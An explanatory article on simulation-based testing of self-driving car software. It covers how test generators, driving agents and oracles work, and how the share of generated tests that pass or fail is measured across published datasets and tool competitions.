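# How many automatically generated driving tests reveal no fault, and what such tests cost

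## What is an automatically generated driving test?

An automatically generated driving test is a simulated drive in which a program, the test generator, creates the road or traffic scene. The generator lays out a course with a start and a goal. A driving simulator puts a virtual car at the start, and the software under test, called the driving agent, drives it toward the goal. A rule called the oracle determines whether the drive passed or failed. Developers turned to simulators because trials in real traffic are expensive and have killed people, and to generators because building virtual scenes by hand is laborious, as Gambi, Müller and Fraser (2019) explain in *Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation*.

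One simulated drive can easily take several minutes, while a test of ordinary software takes seconds or milliseconds, according to Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022) in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*. It therefore matters how many drives are worth running. In *Cost-effective Simulation-based Test Selection in Self-driving Cars Software with SDC-Scissor*, Birchler, Ganz and colleagues (2022) introduced a tool that predicts which tests will pass and skips them. They justified it by writing that earlier results had shown that "most of the automatically generated tests do not strongly contribute" to confidence in the car's quality and reliability, and they called such tests "uninformative".

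The successor paper, *Cost-effective Simulation-based Test Selection in Self-driving Cars Software* (2022, published in a journal in 2023), softened "most" to "many". It also changed what the tests fail to contribute to, from establishing confidence to identifying faults. The later claim is much easier to defend, because a drive that the car completes correctly exposes no fault but may still give a developer some reason for confidence.

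### One test from start to verdict

Most of the evidence concerns lane keeping, the task of following a road without leaving one's lane. *SBST Tool Competition 2021* (Panichella, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard set-up, which comes from a contest between test generators at the Search-Based Software Testing workshop (SBST). The set-up has one flat road through green grass on a sunny day, with two lanes of fixed width and no other traffic.

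A test begins as a list of points on a square map, 200 metres on each side. The contest software joins the points with a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic polynomials that passes through every point. This curve becomes the centre line of the road. The first point is the start and the last is the goal.

If the road passes a validity check, the simulator builds it in three dimensions. Nearly all the lane-keeping studies use BeamNG.tech, the research version of a commercial driving game. Its soft-body physics treats a car as a mesh of small masses and springs, so inertia and uneven weight affect the drive much as they would on a real road.

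The agent then drives while the oracle measures how much of the car's area is outside the lane. If that share exceeds a preset tolerance, the oracle records an "out of bound episode" and the test fails. One of the two set-ups in 2021 had a tolerance of 0.85, so a test failed only if more than 85% of the car was outside the lane. A car with half its body across the line would still pass. The number of failures therefore depends on the tolerance chosen.

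Before all of this, a validity check rejects roads that cross or overlap themselves, turn too sharply, or leave the map. For example, if no car could take a bend without swinging into the opposite lane, a failure there is not evidence of a fault in the software. Müller (2018), in *Evolutionary Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis on one of the generators below, generalized this by requiring that the car always have a chance of reaching the goal inside its lane, so that any failure is the car's own.

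If a road crosses itself, two stretches of lane running in different directions share the same patch of asphalt, so it is unclear whether a car there has left its lane. A road can also leave the map, where the simulation contains no ground. This can happen even when all the points that define the road are on the map, because the curve between two points near the edge may extend past it. The contest software reports invalid roads like these without running them and does not count them as failed tests.

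### How three generators make roads

A generator that places road points at random rarely produces a valid road. *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems* (2022) puts the chance that six random points on the map form a valid road at 0.0036, or about one in 280. The paper's method raises this chance to 0.48 by picking random curvatures (the inverse of a bend's radius) and computing the points from them. It starts from a fixed point and heading, draws five curvatures of at most 0.07 to either side (a radius of at least about 14 metres), and advances 15 metres for each, so no step turns the road by more than about 60 degrees.

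The AsFault generator, which Gambi, Müller and Fraser presented in 2019, builds roads from straight pieces and turns. As Müller describes it, the program puts a straight piece at a random spot on the map's edge, pointing inwards, and adds random pieces until the road reaches the edge again. If a new piece makes the road cross itself, the program backtracks and tries another. Separate roads may cross to form a network with junctions, and the test prescribes a path through it. An optional genetic algorithm then refines the tests. It simulates each one, scores it by how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane, and makes new tests from the high scorers by swapping the tails of two roads, exchanging whole roads between networks or replacing single pieces. Khatiri, Birchler and colleagues (2021), in the first preprint of *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing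 of Self-driving Cars Software*, used only roads that AsFault had made at random, because they wanted an unbiased sample.

Frenetic, an entry in the 2021 contest, describes a road by its curvature and applies a genetic algorithm to the list of curvatures. It is named after Frenet frames, pairs of axes that travel along a curve, one pointing forwards and the other sideways. To find roads that make the car leave its lane, the algorithm maximises the distance between the car and the lane's centre (Arcaini, Castellano and colleagues, 2021, *Targeting failures with scenario generation*). An extra mechanism keeps the roads from becoming too alike. In the contest's two-hour runs, Frenetic produced 181 roads on average, of which 46 were still invalid, mainly because their turns were too sharp. A later version, FreneticV, is designed to produce fewer invalid roads.

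AmbieGen stores a road as a table with one column per segment. Each column gives the segment's type (straight, right or left) and either a length of 5 to 50 metres for a straight or an angle of 5 to 85 degrees for a turn. *AmbieGen tool at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (Humeniuk, Antoniol and Khomh, 2022) describes the search's two goals, finding roads that push the car off centre and roads that differ from a reference road. The search uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that favours candidates which no other candidate beats on every goal. A few equations for a simplified car replace the simulator during the search and estimate how far the car would stray, so the program can work through 75 generations of 100 roads with little computation. Invalid roads score zero, and about 97% of the roads that AmbieGen delivered in the contest were valid.

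The generators Frenetic, FreneticV and AmbieGen are still in use. They produced the roads for *SensoDat* (2024), a dataset of tests with recorded sensor readings and outcomes. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025) used 36 benchmark collections, all from SensoDat.

### The two driving agents

BeamNG.AI comes with the simulator. Panichella and colleagues call it "omniscient", because it knows the geometry of the whole road in advance. It plans a path that keeps the car inside the lane and as close to the speed limit as possible. It has no need to find the lane in a camera image, so its failures arise in planning and control, never in perception. (Some contests add a second agent, Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. Biagiola and Klikovits (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, contrast it with BeamNG.AI, which follows rules.)

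The risk factor, called the "aggression factor" in older papers, is a parameter that controls how aggressively BeamNG.AI drives. At values around 0.7, the car drives smoothly. From about 1.2 upwards, the driving becomes edgy and the car may cut corners. The SDC-Scissor studies use three settings, which they label cautious (1.0), moderate (1.5) and reckless (2.0).

Driver.AI is an open-source planner that ships with AsFault. It also knows the road, and it works out a maximum speed for every bend:

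v = √(μ·r·g)

Here r is the radius of the bend, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²), and μ is the friction coefficient, which measures the grip between tyre and road. A car of mass m needs a sideways force of m·v²/r to stay on a circle of radius r. On a flat road only friction can supply that force, and it can supply at most μ·m·g. Setting the two forces equal and cancelling m gives the formula above.

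The bends in the SDC-Scissor datasets have radii between 2 and 47 metres. With μ = 0.8, a plausible figure for dry asphalt, the permitted speed in a sharp bend with a radius of 7 metres is v = √(0.8 × 7 × 9.81) ≈ 7.4 m/s, or about 27 km/h. In a gentle bend with a radius of 47 metres, it is v = √(0.8 × 47 × 9.81) ≈ 19.2 m/s, or about 69 km/h. The radius is nearly seven times as large, but the permitted speed is only 2.6 times as high because it grows with the square root of the radius.

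The user has to supply μ, because Driver.AI does not measure it. Birchler and colleagues found their value by trial and error. If the estimate is too high, the car can enter bends too fast. For example, if the true μ in the sharp bend is 0.6, the limit there is 23 km/h, and a car that enters at 27 km/h will slide wide.

Neither agent encounters other road users. Tests of complete driving systems add other vehicles and pedestrians, and their oracles check for collisions or traffic violations, as in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021).

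### A failing test is not yet a fault

A fault is a defect in the driving software, and a failing test doesn't prove that there is one. If Driver.AI slides out of that bend, the test fails, but the program may have computed exactly what it should have from a bad number. Somebody still has to find the cause. Similarly, when BeamNG.AI leaves the lane at its reckless setting, it may simply be driving as the risk factor is meant to make it drive.

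The SDC-Scissor tool papers do not distinguish between a failed test and a fault. Birchler and colleagues count a test as exposing a fault when the car departs from its lane, and call it "unsafe"; they call all other tests "safe" and deem them irrelevant. The longer study by Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues is more careful, describing a failed test as potentially revealing an issue. It also reports that no earlier versions of its two agents existed, so the researchers could change the agents' behaviour only through parameters such as the risk factor. They therefore had no pair of versions, one with a known defect and one without, on which to check whether failing tests point to real faults.

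The number of failing tests can also overstate the number of faults. A hundred failing tests on sharp left-hand bends could all come from one wrong line of code, and the last ninety-nine would then add little. Panichella and colleagues consider it a waste of computation to expose the same issue repeatedly, so their contest measured the variety of failures as well as their number. It measured variety by comparing the 60 metres of road around each failure, though dissimilar roads are only indirect evidence of distinct faults.

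### How to score a prediction

SDC-Scissor and competing tools use the shape of the road to predict whether a test will pass or fail before running it in the simulator. Researchers score these predictions with three numbers. In an invented example, 30 of 100 generated tests would fail if run, and the tool predicts that 40 will fail.

| | Would fail | Would pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to fail | 24 | 16 | 40 |
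| Predicted to pass | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Precision is the fraction of tests predicted to fail that do fail, here 24/40, or 0.60. Recall is the fraction of failing tests that the tool predicted would fail, here 24/30, or 0.80. A tester who runs only the 40 flagged tests skips 60 simulations and misses six failures. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.69. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a tool with high recall but low precision still gets a low F1 score.

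An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests fail. A tool that predicts failure for every test has perfect recall, and its precision equals the fraction of tests that fail. Such a tool has no skill, but it would reach an F1 score of 0.46 on the 100 tests above, and 0.95 if 90 of them failed.

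## How is the share of fault-revealing tests measured?

Researchers usually measure it as the failure share:

failure share = failing tests / tests executed

Both numbers are easy to obtain, because the oracle labels every drive as a pass or a fail. But papers divide by different totals, and the choice can make the result several times larger or smaller. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 roads and the validity check rejects 200 of them. The tester has time to run 400 of the remaining 800, and 100 of those drives fail. The tester then tries a selection tool on the 400 finished tests, and it picks 150, of which 75 had failed.

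| Denominator | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Valid tests | 100 / 800 | 12.5% |
| Tests executed | 100 / 400 | 25% |
| Tests selected | 75 / 150 | 50% |

All four rows describe the same car on the same roads. The first two count roads the car never drove as passes, so they understate how often it fails. The last row is the selection tool's precision, which depends on the pool of tests as well as the tool. Picking at random from these 400 tests would give a precision of about 25%.

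A developer with one night of computing time may care more about failures per hour, which is the failure share multiplied by the number of drives per hour. At two minutes a drive, the invented campaign finds 7.5 failures an hour. A fast generator can find more failures per hour than a slower one with a higher failure share. In *SCENORITA*, Huai, Almanee and colleagues (2023) tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, with their own generator, scenoRITA, and an older one, AV-Fuzzer. On a map of San Francisco, scenoRITA ran 407.5 scenes an hour and AV-Fuzzer ran 44.2. With equal failure shares, scenoRITA would have found about nine times as many failures per hour. Much of that speed came from a lightweight simulator that moves the car exactly as planned and can run many scenes at once, so an hourly rate depends on the simulator and the hardware as well as the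 tests.

The number of distinct failures is a third measure. If the 100 failing tests in the example fall into eight kinds, the developer has about eight things to investigate. New kinds become rarer as a campaign goes on, so the ratio of distinct failures to tests falls with every extra hour, while the failure share of a random generator stays roughly constant. A count of distinct failures therefore means little without the length of the campaign. (Measures of test order such as APFD, which rewards finding failures early, are different again.)

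### The margin of error

A failure share from a few hundred tests is an estimate. If the tests are independent random draws from one generator, an approximate 95% confidence interval for a share p from n tests is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 100 of 400 drives fail, the failure rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 29% (± 4.2 percentage points). If another generator scored 28% on 400 drives, the difference could be due to chance. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many drives, in this case 1,600, which would take about 53 hours at two minutes each.

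The formula is unreliable when failures are rare. For three failures in 300 drives, its lower limit is below zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.3% to 2.9%. If none of the 300 drives fails, a rule of thumb gives an upper limit of 3/300, so the true share could still be as high as 1%.

Generators that search for failures do not produce independent tests, because they make new tests from old ones that came close to failing. One lucky find can lead to dozens of similar failures, and the formula then gives an interval that is too narrow. Repeating the whole search is safer. Huai and colleagues ran scenoRITA five times on the San Francisco map, for 12 hours each time with the same settings. After they removed duplicates, the runs contained 105, 118, 88, 50 and 70 violations. The second run found more than twice as many as the fourth, so an estimate based on a single run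 would have depended heavily on which run it was.

### Where the oracle draws the line

In one set-up of the 2021 contest, a test failed only when more than 85% of the car was outside its lane. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) counted a lane violation when the car was more than half a metre from the lane's centre. A car 2 metres wide, centred in a lane 4 metres wide, has a metre to spare on each side, so it is still entirely inside the lane when it is half a metre off centre. It must be 2.7 metres off centre to have 85% of its width outside. A drive in which this car's largest deviation is between 0.5 and 2.7 metres therefore passes under the contest's rule and fails under the paper's.

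The strict rule counts harmless drifting as a fault, while the loose rule misses dangerous departures. A generator will also look more productive under the strict rule, even though its roads are no harder. If the simulator records the car's position throughout each drive, researchers can show the size of this effect by recomputing which tests fail at several tolerances, without rerunning any of them.

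The same problem is larger for complete driving systems, because their tests have several oracles. ScenoRITA has five: collisions, driving more than 8 km/h over the speed limit, straddling two lanes for more than about five seconds, and, for passenger comfort, acceleration and braking above 4 m/s². Over 75,900 scenes, these oracles reported 5,617 violations, or one for every 14 scenes. Only 122 were collisions, or one for every 622 scenes. Apollo's apparent failure rate therefore depends mostly on whether hard braking and slow lane changes count as failures.

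### Tests that change their verdict

A flaky test passes on one run and fails on another even though neither the test nor the software has changed. Amini and colleagues measured how common flaky tests are in five set-ups. Three used CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, with different driving agents. These were CARLA's built-in autopilot; Pylot, which combines several neural networks with a conventional controller; and Transfuser, a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands. The other two set-ups used BeamNG with its own driver, once in a small town with other vehicles and once on the contest's empty road.

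The researchers generated 1,000 random tests for each set-up (100 for Transfuser, which took 12 minutes per drive) and ran every test ten times. They fixed the random seeds and the timing of traffic lights where the simulator allowed it. The table gives the percentage of tests whose verdict changed at least once in the ten runs.

| Requirement | CARLA autopilot | Pylot | Transfuser | BeamNG, town | BeamNG, empty road |
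|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 6.0 | 1.2 | 40 | 66.9 | 0.9 |
| Keep clear of other vehicles | 6.6 | 6.4 | 4 | 74.4 | – |
| Keep clear of fixed objects and pavement | 16.3 | 0 | 0 | 32.8 | – |
| Reach the destination | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 22.7 | – |

The two BeamNG columns use the same simulator and driver, but the rate for lane keeping is 0.9% on the empty road and 66.9% in the other scene, so the rate depends heavily on the scene. The low rate is reassuring for the lane-keeping studies, nearly all of which use the empty road. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues also found few flaky tests there, between 1% and 5% depending on how they defined a failing test, and discarded them. A verdict from a single run is much less trustworthy for complete systems in traffic.

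The choice of simulator also affects the measurement. In *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) found that 31.3% of their benchmark scenes were potentially flaky in CARLA, while none were in MetaDrive, another open-source simulator.

Nobody has fully explained the variation. Amini and colleagues ran Pylot's and Transfuser's networks alone and found that they gave the same output for the same input, so they suspect the variation comes from the simulators and the timing of messages between simulator and agent. Both simulators also add random noise to camera images. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several processes running at once) as further sources.

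When tests are flaky, the share that fails depends on how repeated runs are combined. A test that fails with probability 0.1 on each run has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In the BeamNG town, Amini and colleagues found 240 lane-keeping failures when they ran each of 1,000 tests once. When they ran each test ten times and counted it as failed if any run failed, they found 669. The share rose from 24% to 67% with no change to the car or the generator. Since 669 is also the number of tests whose verdict changed between runs, it seems that no test failed all ten times.

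Their figures for CARLA's autopilot, 203 and 611, are harder to accept. If 611 tests fail at least once and only about 60 ever change verdict between runs, about 550 must fail in every run, so a single run should have found all 550 rather than 203.

Amini and colleagues argue that flaky tests should not be deleted as simulator errors. They watched recordings of 40 tests with unstable results, all from CARLA. Only one broke the laws of physics, when the streets vanished and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11, the autopilot or the other vehicles became unstable; in some cases the car began to spin. The remaining 28 were ordinary drives with small differences, such as a car that hit another vehicle on some runs and narrowly missed it on others. A real car that hits a cyclist one time in ten has a serious problem, and deleting the test would hide it.

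Rerunning every test ten times takes a lot of simulation time, but a classifier can limit the reruns. The researchers' classifiers used a test's settings and the measurements from one run to identify tests with unstable measurements, with F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.96. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another approach, called digital siblings, which runs each test in two simulators and gives priority to the results on which they agree. Agreement makes a simulator error less likely, but the approach also gives lower priority to real failures that only one of the simulators can reproduce.

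### Failures that are not the car's fault

When Huai and colleagues reran AV-Fuzzer for 12 hours, it produced 570 scenes, and 190 of them ended in a collision, a failure share of 33%. In 69 of the collisions, another vehicle had driven into the back of the tested car, and in the other 121, another vehicle had changed lanes into it without leaving enough room. The researchers judged that Apollo, the driving system under test, was responsible for none of the collisions, which reduced the failure share to zero.

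A second rival, AutoFuzz, had problems with its simulator. In one configuration, obstacles flickered in and out of Apollo's view. In the other, the simulator sent Apollo no information about pedestrians, and Apollo ran into them. Huai and colleagues were promoting a competing tool, so they had an interest in these results. They also had to use a modified copy of AV-Fuzzer because the original no longer ran. Still, the causes they describe are specific enough for others to check.

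Generators can exclude some impossible scenes in advance. *SCENORITA* (Almanee, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same tool, sets limits for every road user. Pedestrians move at 4.5 to 10.5 km/h and vehicles at 8 to 110 km/h, in the direction of traffic and within the map. If the genetic algorithm crosses a pedestrian with a car and produces a pedestrian moving at 50 km/h, the program replaces the speed with a permitted one. These rules keep bodies and speeds plausible, but road users may still not behave sensibly.

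ScenoRITA therefore also filters collisions by blame. Its oracle excludes a collision if the other vehicle hit the tested car from behind or was crossing a lane boundary at the time. This removes the AV-Fuzzer type of collision, but the rule is crude, because a driving agent that brakes for no reason on a motorway may well be at fault if it is hit from behind. The hard-braking oracle would flag some of these cases as comfort violations.

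### Many failures, one cause

ScenoRITA removes duplicates by comparing what happened at the moment of the violation. For a collision, it records six features: the car's position and speed, the side on which it was hit, and the other road user's type, size and speed. For other violations, it records the position, the speed, how long the violation lasted and, except for lane changes, how large it was. It then uses the clustering algorithm DBSCAN to group violations with similar features, and counts each group once. The totals below add up the paper's results for 20 runs on four maps.

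| Violation | Reported | After removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 122 | 62 |
| Speeding | 1,088 | 208 |
| Unsafe lane change | 2,672 | 565 |
| Fast acceleration | 221 | 71 |
| Hard braking | 1,514 | 240 |
| Total | 5,617 | 1,146 |

Grouping duplicates reduced every five or so reported violations to one, on average. The number of collisions fell only by half, while the number of hard-braking violations fell to less than a sixth, so the duplicates had distorted the proportions of different problems as well as the total. Three of the researchers independently checked the groups in ten experiments, partly by replaying the scenes, and found them correct.

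The 1,146 groups do not correspond one-to-one with faults. The algorithm worked on each run separately, so a violation that occurred in all five runs on a map may count five times. Position is one of the features used for grouping, so a single defect that makes Apollo brake too hard at every junction would produce a group for every junction. Two defects can also end up in one group if they cause similar collisions at the same spot. Only diagnosis can show which violations share a fault. The researchers diagnosed one collision, in which Apollo drove into the back of a slow vehicle that was going straight ahead. Apollo's prediction module had predicted that the vehicle would leave the road to the left, so the planning module did not slow Apollo down until it was too late.

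Other tools compare the tests rather than the failures, which is easier but less direct. AsFault checks the tests for shared road segments, and AV-Fuzzer compares the paths of the other vehicles.

### Sorting outcomes before counting them

*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these corrections into one scheme. It is designed for simulators built on world models, which are generative models that produce, as the car drives, a scene that responds to the car. Because such a simulator can generate situations that no one programmed, including nonsensical ones, WM-Cov labels every outcome before counting any of them as evidence.

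| Label | Meaning | Counts as evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid failure | A plausible, repeatable failure of the driving agent | Yes |
| Valid safety-critical event | A plausible dangerous moment without a confirmed failure | Yes |
| Valid safe drive | A plausible drive without danger | Yes, as coverage |
| Duplicate failure | A failure pattern that has already occurred | Once |
| Conditioning failure | The simulator did not produce the requested scene | No |
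| Artefact or invalid | The simulator, the map or impossible motion caused the outcome | No |

A conditioning failure occurs, for example, when the tester asks for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and gets cars in daylight. Because of such failures, the share of fault-revealing tests can also be calculated out of all tests requested. In one trial, researchers requested 360 drives from a world-model simulator and got 304 complete ones. The other 56 were partial, and most of them were among the longer drives.

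The scheme's main statistic, valid-evidence precision, is the number of valid failures divided by the sum of valid failures and artefacts, where artefacts include invalid and conditioning failures. The researchers labelled 1,219 dangerous-looking events from TeraSim, a generative traffic simulation. They found 230 valid failures, 299 valid safety-critical events and 690 artefacts, so the precision was 230/920, or 25%. A tester who treated all 1,219 events as failures would have reported more than five times as many failures as there were. The share of all tests that reveal a failure can't be calculated from these figures, because the 1,219 events leave out uneventful driving. The events consisted of exactly 230 collisions and 989 cases of hard braking. Every collision therefore appears to have counted as a valid failure regardless of who was to blame, a distinction that was decisive for AV-Fuzzer.

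In a blind check of the labels on 141 cases, the researchers identified artefacts perfectly, but exact agreement across all labels was only 41%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28. Most disagreements were about whether a failure was a duplicate. This sample suggests that people can agree on which failures are the simulator's fault, but that the number of distinct failures depends heavily on who labels them.

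WM-Cov also includes a stopping rule. A campaign may end when new drives add little coverage and few new kinds of valid failure, the confidence interval for the failure rate is narrower than a width the tester has chosen, and the share of artefacts stays low.

### Do people agree with the verdicts?

These corrections all concern tests that fail, but the oracle can also pass a drive that any passenger would call dangerous. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. In BeamNG, a car crossed a speed bump at 50 km/h and headed for solid posts. In CARLA, a car drove through a red light. Both tests passed because the cars stayed in their lanes.

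The researchers showed simulated drives to 50 participants, 37 of them from computer science, to find out how often people and the oracle disagree. Each person watched drives in both simulators, first on a screen and then through a virtual-reality headset, from outside the car and from the driver's seat. After an unrated warm-up road, participants rated the safety of a road without obstacles and one with obstacles from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). In some of the CARLA drives, they could control the car's speed.

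Passing drives received higher ratings than failing ones, and the difference was far too large to be chance. But the ratings agreed only loosely with the pass/fail results. In a random pair of one passing and one failing drive, the passing drive has the higher rating about 66% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no relation. Obstacles made failing drives seem much less safe but had no significant effect on passing ones. The lane-keeping oracle doesn't distinguish between a car that leaves the road onto open grass and one that leaves it into a barrier, but people do. One participant declined to call a drive very unsafe because "there was no threat by driving on the grass".

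The rated drives came from only two generated roads, and the statistical test treated each participant's many ratings as independent, so the significance levels are too optimistic. Human ratings are also not a neutral standard, because participants felt safer when they could control the speed, even though the car still steered itself and sometimes crashed. The experiment supports the lane-keeping oracle as a rough guide on empty roads, but gives reason to doubt it when there are obstacles or traffic lights.

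### What a study needs to report

Readers can compare two failure shares only if both studies give:

- how many tests the generator produced, and how many were valid, ran, failed or were left out of the results;
- whether the generator samples at random or searches for failures, and how often the researchers repeated the search;
- the simulator, the driving agent and its settings, such as BeamNG.AI's risk factor;
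- each oracle's tolerance, with units, and the number of failing tests it produced;
- how many times each test ran, and how several verdicts became one;
- the rules for excluding simulator errors and blameless collisions and for merging duplicates, with the counts before and after.

Huai and colleagues publish their thresholds and their violation counts for every run, with and without duplicates. But one scene can contain several violations, so a reader cannot work out from those counts how many of the 75,900 scenes failed.

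## How many generated tests reveal no fault?

About 60% of the drives passed in each of the two largest sets of lane-keeping tests with published verdicts. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because both figures depend heavily on how the researchers set up the tests. For individual combinations of generator, agent and oracle, the share of passing tests ranges from 4% to 99.9%.

The table lists the labelled datasets. The first six rows come from Birchler and colleagues, the next two from Khatiri and colleagues, and the last from *SensoDat*.

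| Generator | Agent | Oracle: a test fails if | Tests run | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsFault | BeamNG.AI, cautious | car leaves lane | 1,178 | 74% |
| AsFault | BeamNG.AI, moderate | car leaves lane | 5,638 | 55% |
| AsFault | BeamNG.AI, reckless | car leaves lane | 1,729 | 4% |
| Frenetic | BeamNG.AI, cautious | car leaves lane | 4,715 | 72% |
| Frenetic | BeamNG.AI, moderate | car leaves lane | 4,410 | 66% |
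| Frenetic | BeamNG.AI, reckless | car leaves lane | 4,982 | 66% |
| AsFault | Driver.AI | car leaves lane | 5,630 | 81% |
| Probably Frenetic | BeamNG.AI, moderate | car leaves lane | 3,559 | 63% |
| AmbieGen, Frenetic, FreneticV | BeamNG.AI | over half the car is outside the lane | 32,580 | 61% |

### The SDC-Scissor datasets

The first six rows add up to 22,652 tests, of which 13,642 (60%) passed and 9,010 failed. (The paper's text gives 13,207 Frenetic tests, but those in its table add up to 14,107, and only the larger number fits the total.) The 60% depends on how many tests the researchers ran in each of six very different situations. It would be 65% without the 1,729 reckless drives on AsFault roads, and 56% if all six situations counted equally.

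On the AsFault roads, the share of tests that passed fell from 74% to 55% to 4% as the driver's risk factor rose. On the Frenetic roads, however, the moderate and the reckless driver both passed 66% of their tests. Birchler and colleagues note the match but don't explain it. With more than 4,000 drives each, a real difference of about two percentage points could go undetected, but not one as large as the drop on the AsFault roads.

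Some of the drop from 55% to 4% could come from harder roads and not from the driving. Khatiri and colleagues explain that SDC-Scissor takes the agent's settings into account when it generates tests, so different configurations may have faced different roads. The labels also depend on a tolerance that the user sets, and Birchler and colleagues do not report the value they used.

Driver.AI passed 81% of its tests. Khatiri and colleagues attribute this to careful driving, which fits the program's method of calculating a maximum speed for every bend. The researchers report 14,175 results from about 8,500 tests, and BeamNG.AI alone accounts for 8,545 of the results. Driver.AI must therefore have driven mostly roads that BeamNG.AI also drove, although this is hard to reconcile with the statement that the configurations got different roads. If the roads were largely the same, switching from BeamNG.AI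 at its moderate setting to Driver.AI cut the failure share from 45% to 19%.

The newer set of 3,559 tests was created because the simulator's maker had released a version incompatible with the old one. In this set, 2,225 tests passed and 1,334 (37%) failed. The same driver failed a similar share, 34%, on the older Frenetic roads, so changing the simulator version seems to have mattered much less than the driving style or the agent.

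### SensoDat: 39% or 9%?

*SensoDat* contains 19,926 passing and 12,654 failing drives, a failure share of 38.8%. That share depends partly on the tolerance, which the dataset's creators set at 0.5 "in order to have a fairly balanced dataset". A tolerance of 0.85, as in the generator contests, could only have turned failures into passes. The share is therefore weak evidence of how often BeamNG.AI fails on generated roads in general.

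A later study of the same data implies a far lower share of failing tests. In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) selected equal numbers of passing and failing tests. They write that failing tests were rarer, so they kept all of them and matched them with passing ones, for a total of 6,122. The failing half, 3,061 tests, would be 9.4% of the full dataset.

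Two contests that reused the data provide a check. In *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, the baseline tool picked tests at random from a fifth of each of the dataset's 36 collections. Averaged across collections, 37.9% of its picks failed. This average gives every collection equal weight, including one with only 47 tests, from which the baseline apparently picked four. Leaving that one out would change the average by less than half a percentage point, and the other 35 are closer in size, with 525 to 973 tests each.

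In the same results, the share of failing picks ranged from 22% to 56% across collections, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Because the baseline picked only about 88 tests per collection, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 6 points for the real differences between collections. Most collections therefore probably have failure shares between about 25% and 50%, and none is likely to be near 9%.

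Aryan, Birchler and colleagues (2026) describe the other contest in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*. They drew random test suites from the whole dataset and asked tools to put the failing tests first. They don't report what share of tests failed, but one can estimate it from their baseline, which put each suite in random order. On average, the first failing test came after 146 seconds of simulation and the last after 5,781 seconds. In a randomly ordered suite with m failing tests, the first comes on average after about 1/(m + 1) of the total time and the last after about m/(m + 1). Dividing the second time by the first therefore gives roughly m, here about 40. The suites had 105 tests on average, so about 38% of the tests failed. If 9% had failed, the ratio would have been about 10.

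Both checks use the labels stored in the dataset, so they confirm how many tests are labelled as failing, but not whether those labels are correct. That is enough to settle the conflict, because Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues also took their outcomes from the dataset. Their 6,122 tests cannot include even a quarter of the dataset's failing drives. They also report an even split for each generator, which is impossible for the full set because it has 1,425 tests from FreneticV and 2,235 from AmbieGen, both odd numbers. They may have used only some of the collections, or counted only more serious departures from the lane as failures. Without such an explanation, 39% is the figure to use for SensoDat, always stated with the tolerance of 0.5, and the implied 9% should not be quoted as a property of the dataset.

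### The contests between generators

The contests between test generators are a better guide to what happens when somebody tries to make the car fail. Each tool gets the same simulator, agent, oracle, map and amount of time. The contests run only tests with valid roads, so the denominator is the number of valid tests.

The contests of 2023 and 2024 published both numbers. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023) gave six tools three hours per run, and Biagiola and Klikovits used the same set-up for three tools the following year. BeamNG.AI drove at up to 70 km/h and failed a test when 85% of the car was outside the lane (a tolerance of 0.85). Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images, drove at up to 25 km/h and failed at 10% (a tolerance of 0.1). The table gives averages over five or six runs, and the passing shares are calculated from those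 averages.

| Year and tool | BeamNG.AI: valid tests | Failed | Passed | Dave-2: valid tests | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 CRAG | 266 | 43.3 | 83.7% | 129 | 6.0 | 95.3% |
| 2023 EvoMBT | 295 | 13.5 | 95.4% | 161 | 1.4 | 99.1% |
| 2023 RIGAA | 305 | 30.3 | 90.1% | 178 | 4.2 | 97.6% |
| 2023 RoadSign | 220 | 1.8 | 99.2% | 102 | 2.4 | 97.6% |
| 2023 Spirale | 341 | 0.8 | 99.8% | 187 | 0.2 | 99.9% |
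| 2023 WOGAN | 399 | 22.8 | 94.3% | 278 | 0.4 | 99.9% |
| 2024 AmbieGenVAE | 332 | 48.8 | 85.3% | 223 | 2.3 | 99.0% |
| 2024 CRAG | 305 | 41.2 | 86.5% | 198 | 16.8 | 91.5% |
| 2024 OptAngle | 360 | 167.2 | 53.5% | 242 | 3.0 | 98.8% |

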